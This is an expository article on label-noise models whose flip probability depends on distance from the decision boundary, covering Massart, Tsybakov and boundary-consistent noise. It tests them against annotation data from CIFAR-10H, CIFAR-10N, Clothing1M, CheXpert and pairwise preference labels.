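# Label noise that depends on distance from the decision boundary: what the models assume and what can be proved

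## Label flips, decision boundaries and the noise models compared

Label noise means wrong labels in the examples a machine-learning system learns from. In binary classification, the simplest setting, every input belongs to one of two classes, positive or negative. A learning algorithm uses labelled examples to build a classifier, a rule that assigns a class to new inputs. People, instruments and other software supply the labels, and all of them make mistakes. For example, a radiologist may misread a blurry X-ray, or an annotator may take a badly written 7 for a 1.

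The oldest mathematical models of label noise assume that every input is equally likely to be mislabelled. Margin-dependent models are based on the intuition that mistakes are more common near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are harder to classify. This intuition is easy to misstate because "noise", "margin" and "boundary" each refer to several different quantities in the literature, and a theorem about one quantity may be false for another.

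### Clean labels, noisy labels and the best classifier

Suppose inputs x are drawn from a fixed distribution. The clean label of x is the label it should have. Clean labels may be uncertain, so let η(x) be the clean class probability, the probability that x has a positive clean label. If η(x) is 0 or 1 at every input, the clean labels are deterministic.

The Bayes classifier predicts the positive class where η(x) is above one half and the negative class where it is below. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where its prediction switches from one class to the other. No classifier has a lower error, but the Bayes classifier is still wrong one time in ten where η(x) = 0.9. Theorists therefore usually judge a classifier by its excess error, or regret, which is its error minus that of the Bayes classifier. Disagreeing with the Bayes classifier at x raises the probability of error there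 by |2η(x) − 1|, which is 0.8 where η(x) = 0.9 and only 0.02 where η(x) = 0.51. The excess error is the average of this increase over all inputs, counting zero wherever the two classifiers agree.

Now let a noise process flip some of the labels before the learner sees them. Write ρ₊(x) for the probability that it turns a positive clean label at x into a negative one, and ρ₋(x) for the probability of the reverse. Where the two are equal, a single ρ(x) will do. The learner sees only the noisy label, which is positive with probability η̄(x), the noisy class probability. A noisy label can come out positive in two ways. Either the clean label is positive and survives, which has probability (1 − ρ₊(x))·η(x), or the clean label is negative and the noise flips it, which has probability ρ₋(x)·(1 − η(x)). Adding the two gives

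η̄(x) = (1 − ρ₊(x))·η(x) + ρ₋(x)·(1 − η(x)).

This is the first lemma of Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018), in *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, and most of the theory of label noise starts from it or from a special case. When the two flip probabilities are equal, subtracting one half from both sides leaves a simpler form:

η̄(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x))·(η(x) − ½).

Noise therefore multiplies the gap between the class probability and one half by 1 − 2ρ(x). With η(x) = 0.9 and ρ(x) = 0.2, the noisy class probability is 0.74. With ρ(x) = ½, the noisy class probability is one half for any η(x), so both labels are equally likely at that input.

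Papers on Massart and Tsybakov noise, two models defined below, commonly write η(x) for the flip probability, which is ρ in the formulas here.

### Two kinds of nearness, two kinds of uncertainty

An input can be near the boundary in geometric distance or in probability margin. For a halfspace, a classifier whose boundary is a straight line, plane or hyperplane, the geometric distance is |⟨w, x⟩ + t|, where w is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary and t is the offset. The probability margin is how far a class probability is from ½, which is |η(x) − ½| for clean labels and |η̄(x) − ½| for noisy ones.

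Distance from the decision boundary and the clean probability margin often increase together, but they need not. Suppose inputs lie on a line with the boundary at zero, and the clean class probability is η(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−kx)), where k sets how steeply it rises. At distance 0.1, this probability is 0.73 if k = 10, which leaves real doubt about the label, but 0.99995 if k = 100, which is practically certain. If clean labels are deterministic, the margin is one half everywhere, so only distance can distinguish hard inputs from easy ones.

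We also need to separate natural ambiguity from labelling mistakes. Suppose annotators label a certain kind of input positive 80% of the time. The input may be ambiguous by nature, with η(x) = 0.8 and no flips, or it may be plainly positive, with η(x) = 1, and annotators get it wrong a fifth of the time. Both give η̄(x) = 0.8, but only in the second case is there a right answer for a better annotator to recover. Menon and colleagues use "noise" only for the second case, where the labelling process adds uncertainty to whatever was there before. But in the illustrations in *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), the "clean label" of an input is the Bayes classifier's prediction, so even a naturally occurring exception to the majority class counts as something to correct.

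### A running example

One small example will serve to compare the models. Let x be uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, let the true label be the sign of x, and let

ρ(x) = ½·exp(−10|x|).

The curve has the shape that Du and Cai (2015), in *Modelling Class Noise with Symmetric and Asymmetric Distributions*, call Laplace noise. The flip probability is one half at the boundary, 18.4% at distance 0.1 and 0.34% at distance 0.5. Its average over all inputs is 5%, so the natural comparison is with uniform noise that flips every label with probability 5%. Among 1,000 training examples both processes produce about 50 wrong labels, but in very different places:

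| Distance from the boundary | Inputs | Wrong labels, margin-dependent noise | Wrong labels, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 100 | 31.6 | 5 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 100 | 11.6 | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 300 | 6.4 | 15 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 500 | 0.3 | 25 |

More than 60% of the margin-dependent flips fall on the 10% of inputs nearest the boundary. Margin-dependent noise flips labels less often than uniform noise at distances beyond 0.23, where about 77% of inputs lie.

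In both cases, the Bayes classifier predicts the sign of x. A classifier that switches at 0.1 instead of 0 misclassifies 5% of inputs. Since the Bayes classifier makes no errors on clean labels, this classifier's clean excess error is 5 percentage points. Label noise multiplies the excess at each input by 1 − 2ρ(x), which reduces the total to 4.5 points under uniform noise and 1.8 points under margin-dependent noise. The average flip rate, 5% in both cases, therefore does not determine how much a given mistake raises the error measured on noisy labels.

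### The models, from one rate to a shrinking bound

Uniform noise has a single parameter, the probability that a label is flipped, which is the same for every example and applies independently to each. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) illustrates it with a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers. Sometimes a search misses a smuggler's stash, or finds goods that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's luggage. The probability of such errors must stay below one half. At one half the labels carry no information about the true rule, and above one half they fit its opposite better. Theorists also call this random classification noise, while applied papers such as *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) often call it "symmetric noise".

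Class-conditional noise flips the labels of positive inputs at a constant rate ρ₊ and those of negative inputs at a constant rate ρ₋. A screening programme that misses a fifth of tumours but seldom reports one in a healthy patient would fit this model, with ρ₊ = 0.2 and ρ₋ close to zero. The usual requirement is ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1. Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that this allows one of the rates to reach or exceed one half. Within a class, however, the model makes clear and borderline cases equally likely to be mislabelled.

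The remaining models are all instance-dependent, meaning that the flip probability varies with the input. In the most general form, which *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017) presents alongside the two simpler models, it depends on both the input and its true class. This form needs some restriction, because unrestricted noise could flip every label. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x) < 1 at every input. Menon and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that the sum stays below 1 by at least some fixed gap across all inputs. The running example satisfies the first condition except at x = 0, a point of probability zero where the sum equals 1, but it fails the second because the sum gets arbitrarily close to 1 near that point.

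Massart noise bounds the flip probability by a constant ρ_max below one half, so ρ(x) ≤ ρ_max at every input. Within that bound, the rate may vary in any way. Diochnos motivates the model with inputs near a decision boundary, which are easier to mislabel because they resemble members of the other class, but the definition does not require flips to be more common there. On the interval of the running example, annotators who never erred within distance 0.5 of the boundary and erred 40% of the time beyond it would produce Massart noise with ρ_max = 0.4. The running example itself is not Massart noise, because its flip probability rises to one half.

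Tsybakov noise removes the ceiling and restricts the share of very noisy inputs. In the form that *Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) gives for halfspaces, there are constants A > 0 and α between 0 and 1 such that, for every t with 0 < t ≤ ½,

Pr[ρ(x) ≥ ½ − t] ≤ A·t^(α/(1−α)).

With α = ½ and A = 2, the right-hand side is 2t, so at most 20% of inputs may have a flip probability of 0.4 or more, and at most 2% may have one of 0.49 or more. A smaller α weakens the restriction for small t, and *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* (2020) notes that this makes learning harder. The running example satisfies the condition with α = ½ and any A slightly above 2. Every Massart process also satisfies it for a large enough A, since no input has a flip probability above the ceiling.

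The Tsybakov condition limits how many inputs are very noisy but not where they lie, although Diochnos introduces it as a refinement of the idea of noise near the boundary. Suppose we reverse the running example by setting ρ(x) = ½·exp(−10(1 − |x|)). Labels are now almost random at the two ends of the interval and almost always correct at the boundary. Because |x| and 1 − |x| have the same distribution, the share of inputs whose flip probability exceeds any given level is the same as before, so the Tsybakov condition holds with the same constants.

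Part of the confusion arises because statisticians also speak of a Tsybakov margin condition on the distribution of inputs and labels, which limits the share of inputs whose class probability is near one half. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* uses this condition as an assumption about how distinguishable the classes are, separate from its assumption about flips. If the clean labels are deterministic, the noisy probability margin is exactly ½ − ρ(x), and the condition on flips becomes a margin condition on the noisy labels. "Near the boundary" then means that the noisy class probability η̄ is near one half, whatever the input's geometric distance from the boundary.

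The boundary-consistent noise model of Menon and colleagues ties label flips to the decision boundary. It uses a score s(x), such as the signed distance to a hyperplane, and two functions, f₊ and f₋, that turn the score into flip probabilities: ρ₊(x) = f₊(s(x)) and ρ₋(x) = f₋(s(x)). The model imposes three conditions.

(a) The score respects the order of the clean class probabilities: if η(x) < η(x′), then s(x) < s(x′).

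(b) Both f₊ and f₋ are non-decreasing in the score up to s₀ and non-increasing after it, where s₀ is the supremum of the scores of inputs with η(x) ≤ ½. Flips are therefore most likely where the Bayes classifier switches from one label to the other.

(c) The difference f₊(z) − f₋(z) never increases as the score z rises.

Condition (c) looks obscure, as Menon and colleagues concede, but it is meant to keep noisy class probabilities in the same order as clean ones. It holds automatically when the two flip functions are equal or both are constant. To see what can go wrong without it, take two inputs on the positive side of the boundary with η = 0.6 and η = 0.7. Let f₊ be 0.3 at both, and let f₋ fall from 0.3 at the first to 0 at the second. Conditions (a) and (b) permit this, since neither function rises with distance. But the noisy class probabilities are 0.54 and 0.49, so the input that is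 more likely to be positive now looks less likely to be. Condition (c) forbids this case because the difference f₊ − f₋ rises from 0 to 0.3.

Under this model, the probability of a flip cannot increase with distance from the boundary, but it need not decrease either, so uniform and class-conditional noise are both special cases. The model still requires a fixed gap below 1. The running example meets (a), (b) and (c) but falls just outside the model because its flip probability peaks at exactly one half. It would satisfy the model if the peak were 0.49.

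Polynomial-margin diminishing noise, from Zhang and colleagues, gives up monotonicity and keeps only an upper bound that tightens away from the boundary. It has three constants: t₀, between 0 and ½, and c₁ and c₂, both positive. The conditions are

ρ₊(x) ≤ c₁·(1 − η(x))^(1+c₂) wherever η(x) ≥ ½ + t₀, and

ρ₋(x) ≤ c₁·η(x)^(1+c₂) wherever η(x) ≤ ½ − t₀.

The constant t₀ sets the half-width of a zone around η(x) = 1/2 in which labels may flip with any probability up to 1. Outside the zone, c₁ scales the bound on the flip probability and c₂ sets how fast the bound shrinks as η(x) approaches 0 or 1. With t₀ = 0.2 and c₁ = c₂ = 1, the flip probability is unrestricted where η(x) lies between 0.3 and 0.7, but a positive label may flip at most 4% of the time where η(x) = 0.8 and at most 1% of the time where η(x) = 0.9. A large c₁ can make the bound too loose to rule anything out near the edge of the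 zone. But for any c₁, flips must become rarer than natural exceptions to the majority class as η(x) gets close to 0 or 1.

The zone and the bound both depend on x only through the clean probability margin |η(x) − ½|, not through its distance from the decision boundary in input space. Zhang and colleagues present their family as much more general than boundary-consistent noise, and as covering noise that does not depend on the input. That holds inside the zone and anywhere else the clean labels are uncertain enough. Where η(x) = 1, however, the bound on ρ₊(x) is zero. Polynomial-margin diminishing noise therefore allows no flips when clean labels are deterministic, so the family excludes both the running example and uniform 5% noise on the same inputs.

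| Model | May the flip rate vary with the input? | Must it fall with distance? | May it reach one half? | What is bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | No | No | No | The single rate ρ, below ½ |
| Class-conditional | Only through the true class | No | One of the two rates may | ρ₊ + ρ₋, below 1 |
| Massart | Yes, freely | No | No | ρ(x) at every input, by ρ_max < ½ |
| Tsybakov | Yes, freely | No | It may come arbitrarily close, on few inputs | The share of inputs with ρ(x) ≥ ½ − t |
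| Boundary-consistent | Yes, through the score | It may not rise, but may stay flat | Not if ρ₊ = ρ₋; otherwise one rate may | ρ₊(x) + ρ₋(x), below 1 by a fixed gap |
| Polynomial-margin diminishing | Yes | No; only the upper bound falls, and with the clean probability margin | Yes, and it may exceed it where \|η(x) − ½\| < t₀ | Flips of the likelier label outside that zone |

### How the boundary entered the models

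Angluin and Laird published the uniform model in 1988. Tom Bylander, in *Learning Probabilistically Consistent Linear Threshold Functions* (1997) and in further work in 1998, studied halfspaces with what became known as monotonic noise, in which a wrong label becomes less likely the farther an input lies from the separating hyperplane. Meanwhile, statisticians were working on conditions defined without reference to the hyperplane. *Learning Halfspaces with Tsybakov Noise* credits Mammen and Tsybakov (1999) with the first version of its noise condition and Tsybakov (2004) with the refined one. The bounded condition takes its name from a 2006 paper by Massart and Nédélec.

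Du and Cai reasoned that annotators of handwritten digits rarely mislabel a legible digit and often mislabel an ambiguous one, so they proposed "boundary-conditional" noise for linear classifiers. With the boundary at wᵀx = 0, the flip probability is ρ(x) = ½·exp(−(wᵀx)²) in their Gaussian-noise model and ρ(x) = ½·exp(−|wᵀx|) in their Laplace-noise model. The length of w sets how quickly the noise fades with distance from the boundary, and the running example is one-dimensional with w = 10. Both curves equal one half at the boundary and 18.4% where |wᵀx| = 1. The Gaussian curve is higher between those points and falls much faster beyond them, reaching 0.9% at |wᵀx| = 2, against 6.8% for the Laplace curve. Du and Cai also showed that ordinary logistic and probit regression can be written in the same form, which limits what anyone can learn about flips from noisy labels alone.

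The 2016 preprint *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* generalised the idea beyond hyperplanes and deterministic labels, and Menon and colleagues gave it its present form in 2018. Both "boundary-conditional" and "boundary-consistent" noise are shortened to BCN, so the abbreviation is ambiguous. Newer work often returns to the simpler halfspace setting. In *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026), Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan use a model they trace to Bylander. They call noise margin-dependent when the flip probability is any function g of the distance to the hyperplane with values up to one half, and margin-monotone when g never increases with distance.

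### What a margin-dependent model takes for granted

These models differ in detail, but a typical one makes most of the following assumptions. Each can fail separately.

- The noise is centred on the true boundary. In the models of Du and Cai and of Mazumdar and colleagues, the hyperplane that fixes the true label also fixes the flip probability. Menon and colleagues call this crucial, because noise centred on some other hyperplane would have no necessary connection with the clean class probabilities. Annotators who all apply too strict a standard would violate it, since their errors would gather on one side, between their own boundary and the true one.

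- Flips become less likely with distance. Du and Cai require a strict decrease on each side of the boundary, while boundary-consistent and margin-monotone noise also permit flat stretches. A group of clear-cut inputs that annotators regularly misunderstand would break both versions.

- The flip probability peaks at no more than one half. Du and Cai set the peak to exactly one half, so that a label on the boundary is a coin toss. Without some such limit a majority of annotators could be wrong about the same input, and more labels for that input would only confirm the error.

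- Flips are independent from one example to the next. The assumption goes back to Angluin and Laird's coin tosses, and a single careless annotator who labels a whole batch is enough to violate it.

- Sometimes, the two sides of the boundary are symmetric. Du and Cai state this as a separate assumption and doubt that it always holds. Their asymmetric versions multiply the score by a factor λ on the positive side only. With Laplace noise and λ = 0.3, a positive input at a score of 1 has a 37% chance of a wrong label, and a negative input equally far from the boundary has an 18% chance.

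## Where human annotators make their mistakes

Testing whether people's labelling errors are concentrated near a decision boundary requires trustworthy clean labels, a measure of each input's distance from the boundary, and enough labels per input to estimate how often people mislabel it. The best-known test meets each requirement only weakly. The larger image collections have far more labels but no agreed measure of distance.

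### The headline ratings

Du and Cai tested their assumption on data that Snow and colleagues collected in 2008 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Non-experts rated the emotional tone of 100 news headlines from −100 (strongly negative) to 100 (strongly positive), with ten ratings per headline, and experts supplied a reference score on the same scale. Du and Cai kept only the sign of each rating and took the sign of the expert score as the clean label. They then computed the share of ratings with the wrong sign for each headline. This error rate peaks where the expert score is near zero and falls towards both ends of the scale, which in their view "clearly verifies" the assumption.

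The general shape is probably real, but the method exaggerates the peak. A rating of exactly 0 counts as a third class, neutral. If the expert score is 5 and an annotator answers 0, that counts as an error, even though the annotator has not confused positive with negative. If the expert score is 0, any nonzero rating is an error. The plot's vertical axis runs from 0.2 to 0.9, whereas Du and Cai's own two-class models cap the flip probability at 0.5.

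Experts can also be wrong about the sign of a mild headline. Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of headlines, whether mild or strong, and the experts get the sign wrong on 30% of the mildest ones. The measured error rate is then 38% for the mildest headlines and 20% for the rest, so a peak appears even though the annotators' errors do not depend on distance.

Du and Cai also smoothed the curve by averaging neighbouring headlines. This was reasonable with only ten ratings per headline, because a headline with a true error rate of 30% will usually have an observed rate between 10% and 60%. But averaging hides exceptions that would count against the assumption, such as a strongly worded headline that most people misread.

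The axis starts at 0.2, which implies that roughly a fifth of ratings had the wrong sign even where the smoothed curve is lowest. The headline data therefore support an error rate that declines with distance, but not to zero.

### Errors that remain on easy cases

Perception researchers have studied the same question under better control, because they can set the strength of a stimulus themselves. In any task where people compare a noisy impression with a threshold, errors should become less frequent with distance from the threshold. Suppose an annotator's impression of a headline is its true score plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the annotator reports the sign of the impression. The sign is wrong half the time at a true score of 0, 16% of the time at 30 and 2% of the time at 60.

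The psychometric function describes how performance depends on the strength of a stimulus, for example how often an observer detects a pattern at a given contrast. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, use a general form that can be written as

ψ(x) = g + (1 − g − ℓ)·F(x).

Here ψ(x) is the probability of a correct answer at stimulus strength x, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. g is the success rate of pure guessing, which is one half when there are two choices. ℓ keeps performance below 100% however strong the stimulus, because observers sometimes blink, lose concentration or press the wrong key. These "lapses" do not depend on how hard the stimulus is to judge.

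Wichmann and Hill use "lapse rate" for ℓ, the share of wrong answers that remains on the easiest cases. Other researchers use it for the share of trials on which the observer is not attending. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that a lapse rate of 5% in this second sense leaves 97.5% correct answers, because half of all blind guesses between two options are right. From here on, "lapse rate" has the second meaning.

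Even one lapse can badly distort a model that doesn't allow for lapses. In an example from Wichmann and Hill, an observer has answered all 49 trials correctly at the highest stimulus strength, then blinks on the fiftieth and guesses wrong. If the fitted curve must rise to 100%, this error cuts its estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the curve can level off slightly below 100%, the slope hardly changes, to 1.062. The first fit changes so much because the likelihood function heavily penalises any error to which the model assigns a probability near zero.

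Models in which the noise rate vanishes with distance from the boundary have the same weakness. In the running example, where ρ(x) = ½·exp(−10|x|), a wrong label at distance 1 has a probability of about 0.00002. It lowers the log-likelihood by 10.7, compared with 0.7 for a wrong label at the boundary. A learner that fits this model will therefore move the boundary a long way to avoid treating a few such labels as wrong.

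A floor on the flip probability also puts a larger share of the wrong labels far from the boundary. Suppose annotators are inattentive on 5% of inputs and guess the label at random. The flip probability becomes 0.025 + 0.95·½·exp(−10|x|), and the number of wrong labels among 1,000 examples rises from 50 to about 72. The tenth of inputs nearest the boundary then holds 45% of the wrong labels, down from 63%, and the half farthest away holds 18%, up from less than 1%.

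The size of the floor depends on the task. Wichmann and Hill restrict it to at most 6% in their fits and treat higher rates as a sign that something went wrong with the experiment. But Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, found much higher rates in rats. They trained 17 rats to judge whether a series of flashes, clicks or both came faster or slower than 12.5 per second. The total lapse probability was 6% when the rats had both flashes and clicks, 17% with flashes alone and 21% with clicks alone. When the researchers changed the reward for one of the two responses, only the lapses towards that response changed. They conclude that lapses partly reflect deliberate exploration of uncertain options. Rats are very different from human annotators, but paid workers also respond to incentives, and the same paper cites human studies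 in which lapses vary between stimuli.

A constant floor on the flip probability is compatible with boundary-consistent noise, where the probability may level off, and with Massart noise as long as the peak stays below one half. It contradicts Du and Cai's Gaussian and Laplace curves. It also contradicts polynomial-margin diminishing noise, which allows no flips where the clean label is certain. A floor that differs between kinds of input is harder to accommodate, because two inputs at the same distance from the boundary can then have different flip probabilities.

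### Half a million judgments of small photographs

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships. Its original labels are considered almost free of mistakes, which makes it useful for studying human error. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 new judgments of the 10,000 test images, about 51 per image, and called the result CIFAR-10H. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because many of its images are close to the category boundaries, whereas people seldom disagree about sharper pictures of distinct objects. Participants had no time limit. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers excluded the 14 of 2,571 participants who scored below 75% on these checks.

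*Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) reports that annotators agreed strongly on most images and were divided on a smaller number. They most often confused cats with dogs, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1 on the measure of label uncertainty used in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021).

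Battleday and colleagues went on to model the judgments with distances, which makes their work the nearest thing to a direct test on natural images. They described each image by a list of numbers, usually taken from a neural network, and measured its distance d from each category. The similarity to a category is exp(−d), and people choose a category with a probability proportional to its similarity raised to a power γ. With only two categories, the probability of choosing the second is

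1 / (1 + exp(γ·(d₂ − d₁))).

The probability that an annotator chooses the second category is one half where the image's distances from the two categories, d₁ and d₂, are equal, and it shrinks as the image moves towards the first category. In the simplest version, each distance is the squared distance from the category's average member. The difference d₂ − d₁ then changes linearly across the space, so the boundary is a hyperplane and the exponent is proportional to the distance from it. This gives the same curve, 1/(1 + exp(|wᵀx|)), as Du and Cai's version of logistic regression.

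Models of this kind described the human choices well when the image features were rich enough, and they outperformed plain neural-network outputs most on ambiguous images. This supports the idea that distance governs disagreement, but it is weaker evidence than an independent test, because the researchers fitted γ to the human judgments, along with the weight of each feature in the more flexible versions. To some extent they were looking for a space in which distance predicts disagreement.

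Disagreement between annotators may not be error at all. Peterson and colleagues treat the spread of human answers as useful information about what an image looks like. They read it as an estimate of η(x) rather than of ρ(x), and we cannot tell from the answers alone which reading is right. We can use the original label to decide which answers are wrong, but only if we assume that someone knew what the photograph showed.

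### Cheaper labels and more mistakes

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) wanted labels closer to what a company would get from ordinary crowd work. For CIFAR-10N, they had three Mechanical Turk workers label each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Workers earned three cents for every ten images, plus a possible bonus. The researchers rejected only obvious spam, such as workers giving the same answer every time. Between 17% and 18% of the labels in each of the three sets were wrong, compared with about 5% in CIFAR-10H. A majority vote reduced the error to 9%, and 40% of images had at least one wrong label.

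Both projects used the same ten classes, so distance alone cannot explain a difference this large. Wei and colleagues attribute it to the attention checks and other controls in CIFAR-10H. Image size may also have contributed, because CIFAR-10H participants saw the images enlarged to 160 by 160 pixels, while the CIFAR-10N tasks used images of 32 by 32. Haste is not an obvious explanation, because the time per image was about the same. CIFAR-10N workers took 47 seconds on average for ten images, and CIFAR-10H participants took 15 minutes for 200. Whatever the cause, the flip probability of an image depends on the labelling procedure as well as on the image.

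Error rates also depend on the worker. Wei and colleagues divided the images at random into ten batches of 5,000, so the batches should have been equally difficult. Yet in one of the three label sets, the error rate was 12.9% in batch 5 and 28.2% in batch 3. Chance would typically shift a batch's rate by only half a percentage point. Wei and colleagues suspect that batch 3 attracted more workers who submitted poor answers on purpose. If every batch had matched batch 5's error rate, that label set would have had more than a quarter fewer errors.

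The three labels per image allow a rough check on how much errors cluster. If every image in batch 5 were equally easy and workers erred independently, 34.9% of images would have at least one wrong label. If all three workers erred on exactly the same images, the figure would be about 13%. The actual figure is 30.4%, so errors tend to fall on the same images. In batch 3, the same assumptions of equal difficulty and independence give 58.0%, and the actual figure is 59.4%, so errors there do not cluster. Careless work seems to have hidden the effect of difficulty in that batch.

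A margin-dependent curve can reproduce the batch 5 result. On the interval of the running example, replacing 10 with 3.65 in the exponent raises the average flip rate to the 13.3% observed in that batch. The curve then predicts that 30.9% of images have at least one wrong label, close to the actual 30.4%. But this only shows that difficulty varies between images by about the right amount. A model in which the hard images had no relation to a boundary would fit just as well.

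Wei and colleagues ran a more formal test of whether errors depend on more than an image's class. They trained a neural network on the clean labels, used its internal features to sort the images of each class into five clusters, and counted how often each cluster received each label. For comparison, they generated artificial class-conditional noise with the same average rates. Under that model, all clusters of deer should receive wrong labels in the same proportions. In the human data the proportions clearly differed, with a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. The exact p-value is unreliable because it pools ten repetitions that all use the same human labels. Even so, worker carelessness does not easily explain the result, since workers labeled random batches of images, which would spread careless errors evenly over the clusters.

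The test compares clusters with artificial noise. It does not check whether clusters near another class contain more mistakes than clusters farther away, so it can establish at most that the noise is instance-dependent, not where in the space the errors are.

The class confusions are more suggestive, because they are what one would expect if errors happen between neighbouring classes. Trucks and automobiles were mistaken for each other about 25% to 30% of the time, much more often than other pairs, and animals were mostly mistaken for other animals. In CIFAR-100N, a companion set with 100 classes and one label per image, about 20% of snake and worm images were labelled as the other class, and most classes were usually mistaken for fewer than four others. However, a class-conditional model with unequal rates would produce the same averages.

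CIFAR-100N also contains errors that persist far from the decision boundary. Its overall error rate is 40%, and the most common label for pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong. Workers without the relevant knowledge cannot identify even typical members of such classes. A wrong label may therefore have a probability above one half deep inside the class. Boundary-consistent noise with equal flip rates rules this out, and majority voting makes the wrong label even more likely. Wei and colleagues found that combining three labels helped less with 100 classes than with ten.

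Some labels counted as errors describe the image correctly. Photographs of a man holding a flatfish are a frequent example. The official label is "flatfish", but many workers chose "man". Each image clearly shows both, so its distance from a boundary between the two classes has no obvious meaning.

### Labels taken from web pages

*Clothing1M*, a collection of about a million clothing photographs from shopping sites, is a common example of real label noise. Software assigned its labels from the text around each photograph, and *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise via a Universal Probabilistic Model* (Wang, Han and colleagues) puts their accuracy at about 60%. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) uses Clothing1M to test whether class-conditional noise can describe a real data set.

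Their argument rests on what a classifier can predict. If noise depends only on the true class, then once the class is known, nothing else in the image helps to predict the noisy label. The best a classifier can do is to name the most frequent noisy label for each class. Write w_p for the share of images in class p and M_pq for the probability that an image of class p gets label q. Any classifier's error on new noisy labels must then be at least

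1 − Σ_p w_p·max_q M_pq.

If two classes each have 30% of their labels flipped at random, no classifier can predict the noisy labels with less than 30% error. A lower error on a large held-out set would mean that the flips follow some pattern in the images.

Chen and colleagues trained a network on 500,000 of the noisy examples and tested it on the rest. They used a smaller set of corrected labels to calculate that the error would be at least 38.2% if the noise were class-conditional. The network's error was 16.0%. By their bound, the probability of such a gap arising by chance is below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰. This figure treats the estimated noise rates as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger, but only a very large error in the estimates could remove a gap of 22 percentage points.

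So class-conditional noise does not fit Clothing1M, and neither does the usual form of margin-dependent noise. If the correct label were always the most likely one, even for images on the boundary, the best way to predict the given labels would be to predict the correct ones. The error would then equal the share of labels that are wrong, which is at least 38%. For the error to fall to 16%, a wrong label must be the most likely one for at least 22% of the images. Random labels near a boundary cannot produce this because they are unpredictable, but a systematic mistake could, such as a shop describing all its sweaters as shirts.

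The result is strong evidence that real noise can depend on the input, and evidence against the idea that noise must be highest at the boundary and no greater than one half there. It has little to do with human perception, because software assigned the labels by matching words. Wang and colleagues propose that only "confusing" images, such as a dog that looks like a wolf, are mislabelled. This is doubtful for web-scraped labels, because a clear photograph can appear next to misleading text.

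### Instructions that move the boundary

An instruction for labelling uncertain cases can create systematic errors near the boundary, as it does in some medical data. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, use CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, which may describe a finding as uncertain. Following common practice, Ma and colleagues count every uncertain finding in the training data as negative, but in the official test set, which eight radiologists labelled separately, "uncertain likely" counts as positive.

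A patient with a faint but real finding may thus get a negative training label every time, while a healthy patient with an ambiguous shadow gets a correct one. The errors lie among the doubtful cases, which matches the assumption in margin-dependent models. But they affect only positive patients, and for those with faint findings the flip probability may be close to one. The rule has in effect moved the boundary, and more reports from more radiologists would not correct this as long as the rule stays the same.

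Another of their data sets, DRTiD, seems better for testing the effect of distance. It contains 3,100 photographs of the retina, graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale from normal to severe. The noisy labels come from community health workers and the clean ones from a consensus of experts. Because the grades are ordered, one could compare how often the workers were off by one step with how often they were off by several. An excess of one-step errors would support the boundary hypothesis, but a health worker trained to an outdated standard could produce the same pattern by grading every patient one step too low.

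### Comparing two answers

Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers to the same question is better, and train the model on their choices. The input is now a pair of answers, the clean label says which one is better, and the boundary consists of pairs of equal quality. The usual model of such choices comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each answer a quality score r, and a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

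exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If the two answers' scores differ by Δ, the person prefers the worse answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(|Δ|)). This is the logistic curve in Du and Cai's list, with the quality gap in place of the distance wᵀx. The standard way of learning from preferences therefore assumes margin-dependent noise. Under this model, people choose almost at random between similar answers and almost never make mistakes when one answer is far better.

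The table also shows what happens under two departures from this model, which are illustrations rather than estimates. The third column adds a 5% chance that the annotator is not paying attention and guesses. The last column describes an annotator for whom extra length is worth two units of quality, in cases where the worse answer is the longer one.

| Quality gap | Worse answer preferred, Bradley–Terry | With 5% inattention | With a bias towards length |
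|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 28.0% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 13.8% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 7.0% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 4.7% |

Inattention barely matters for close pairs but more than quadruples the error rate at a gap of 5. The bias towards length does more damage, because it shifts the point at which the annotator is undecided. When the worse answer is longer, this annotator chooses it most of the time until the gap reaches 2. When the better answer is longer, the bias makes the annotator more reliable than the model predicts, with an error rate of 4.7% at a gap of 1. Two pairs with equal quality gaps can therefore have very different flip probabilities. If the bias grows with the difference in length, no quality gap is large enough to guarantee that errors are rare.

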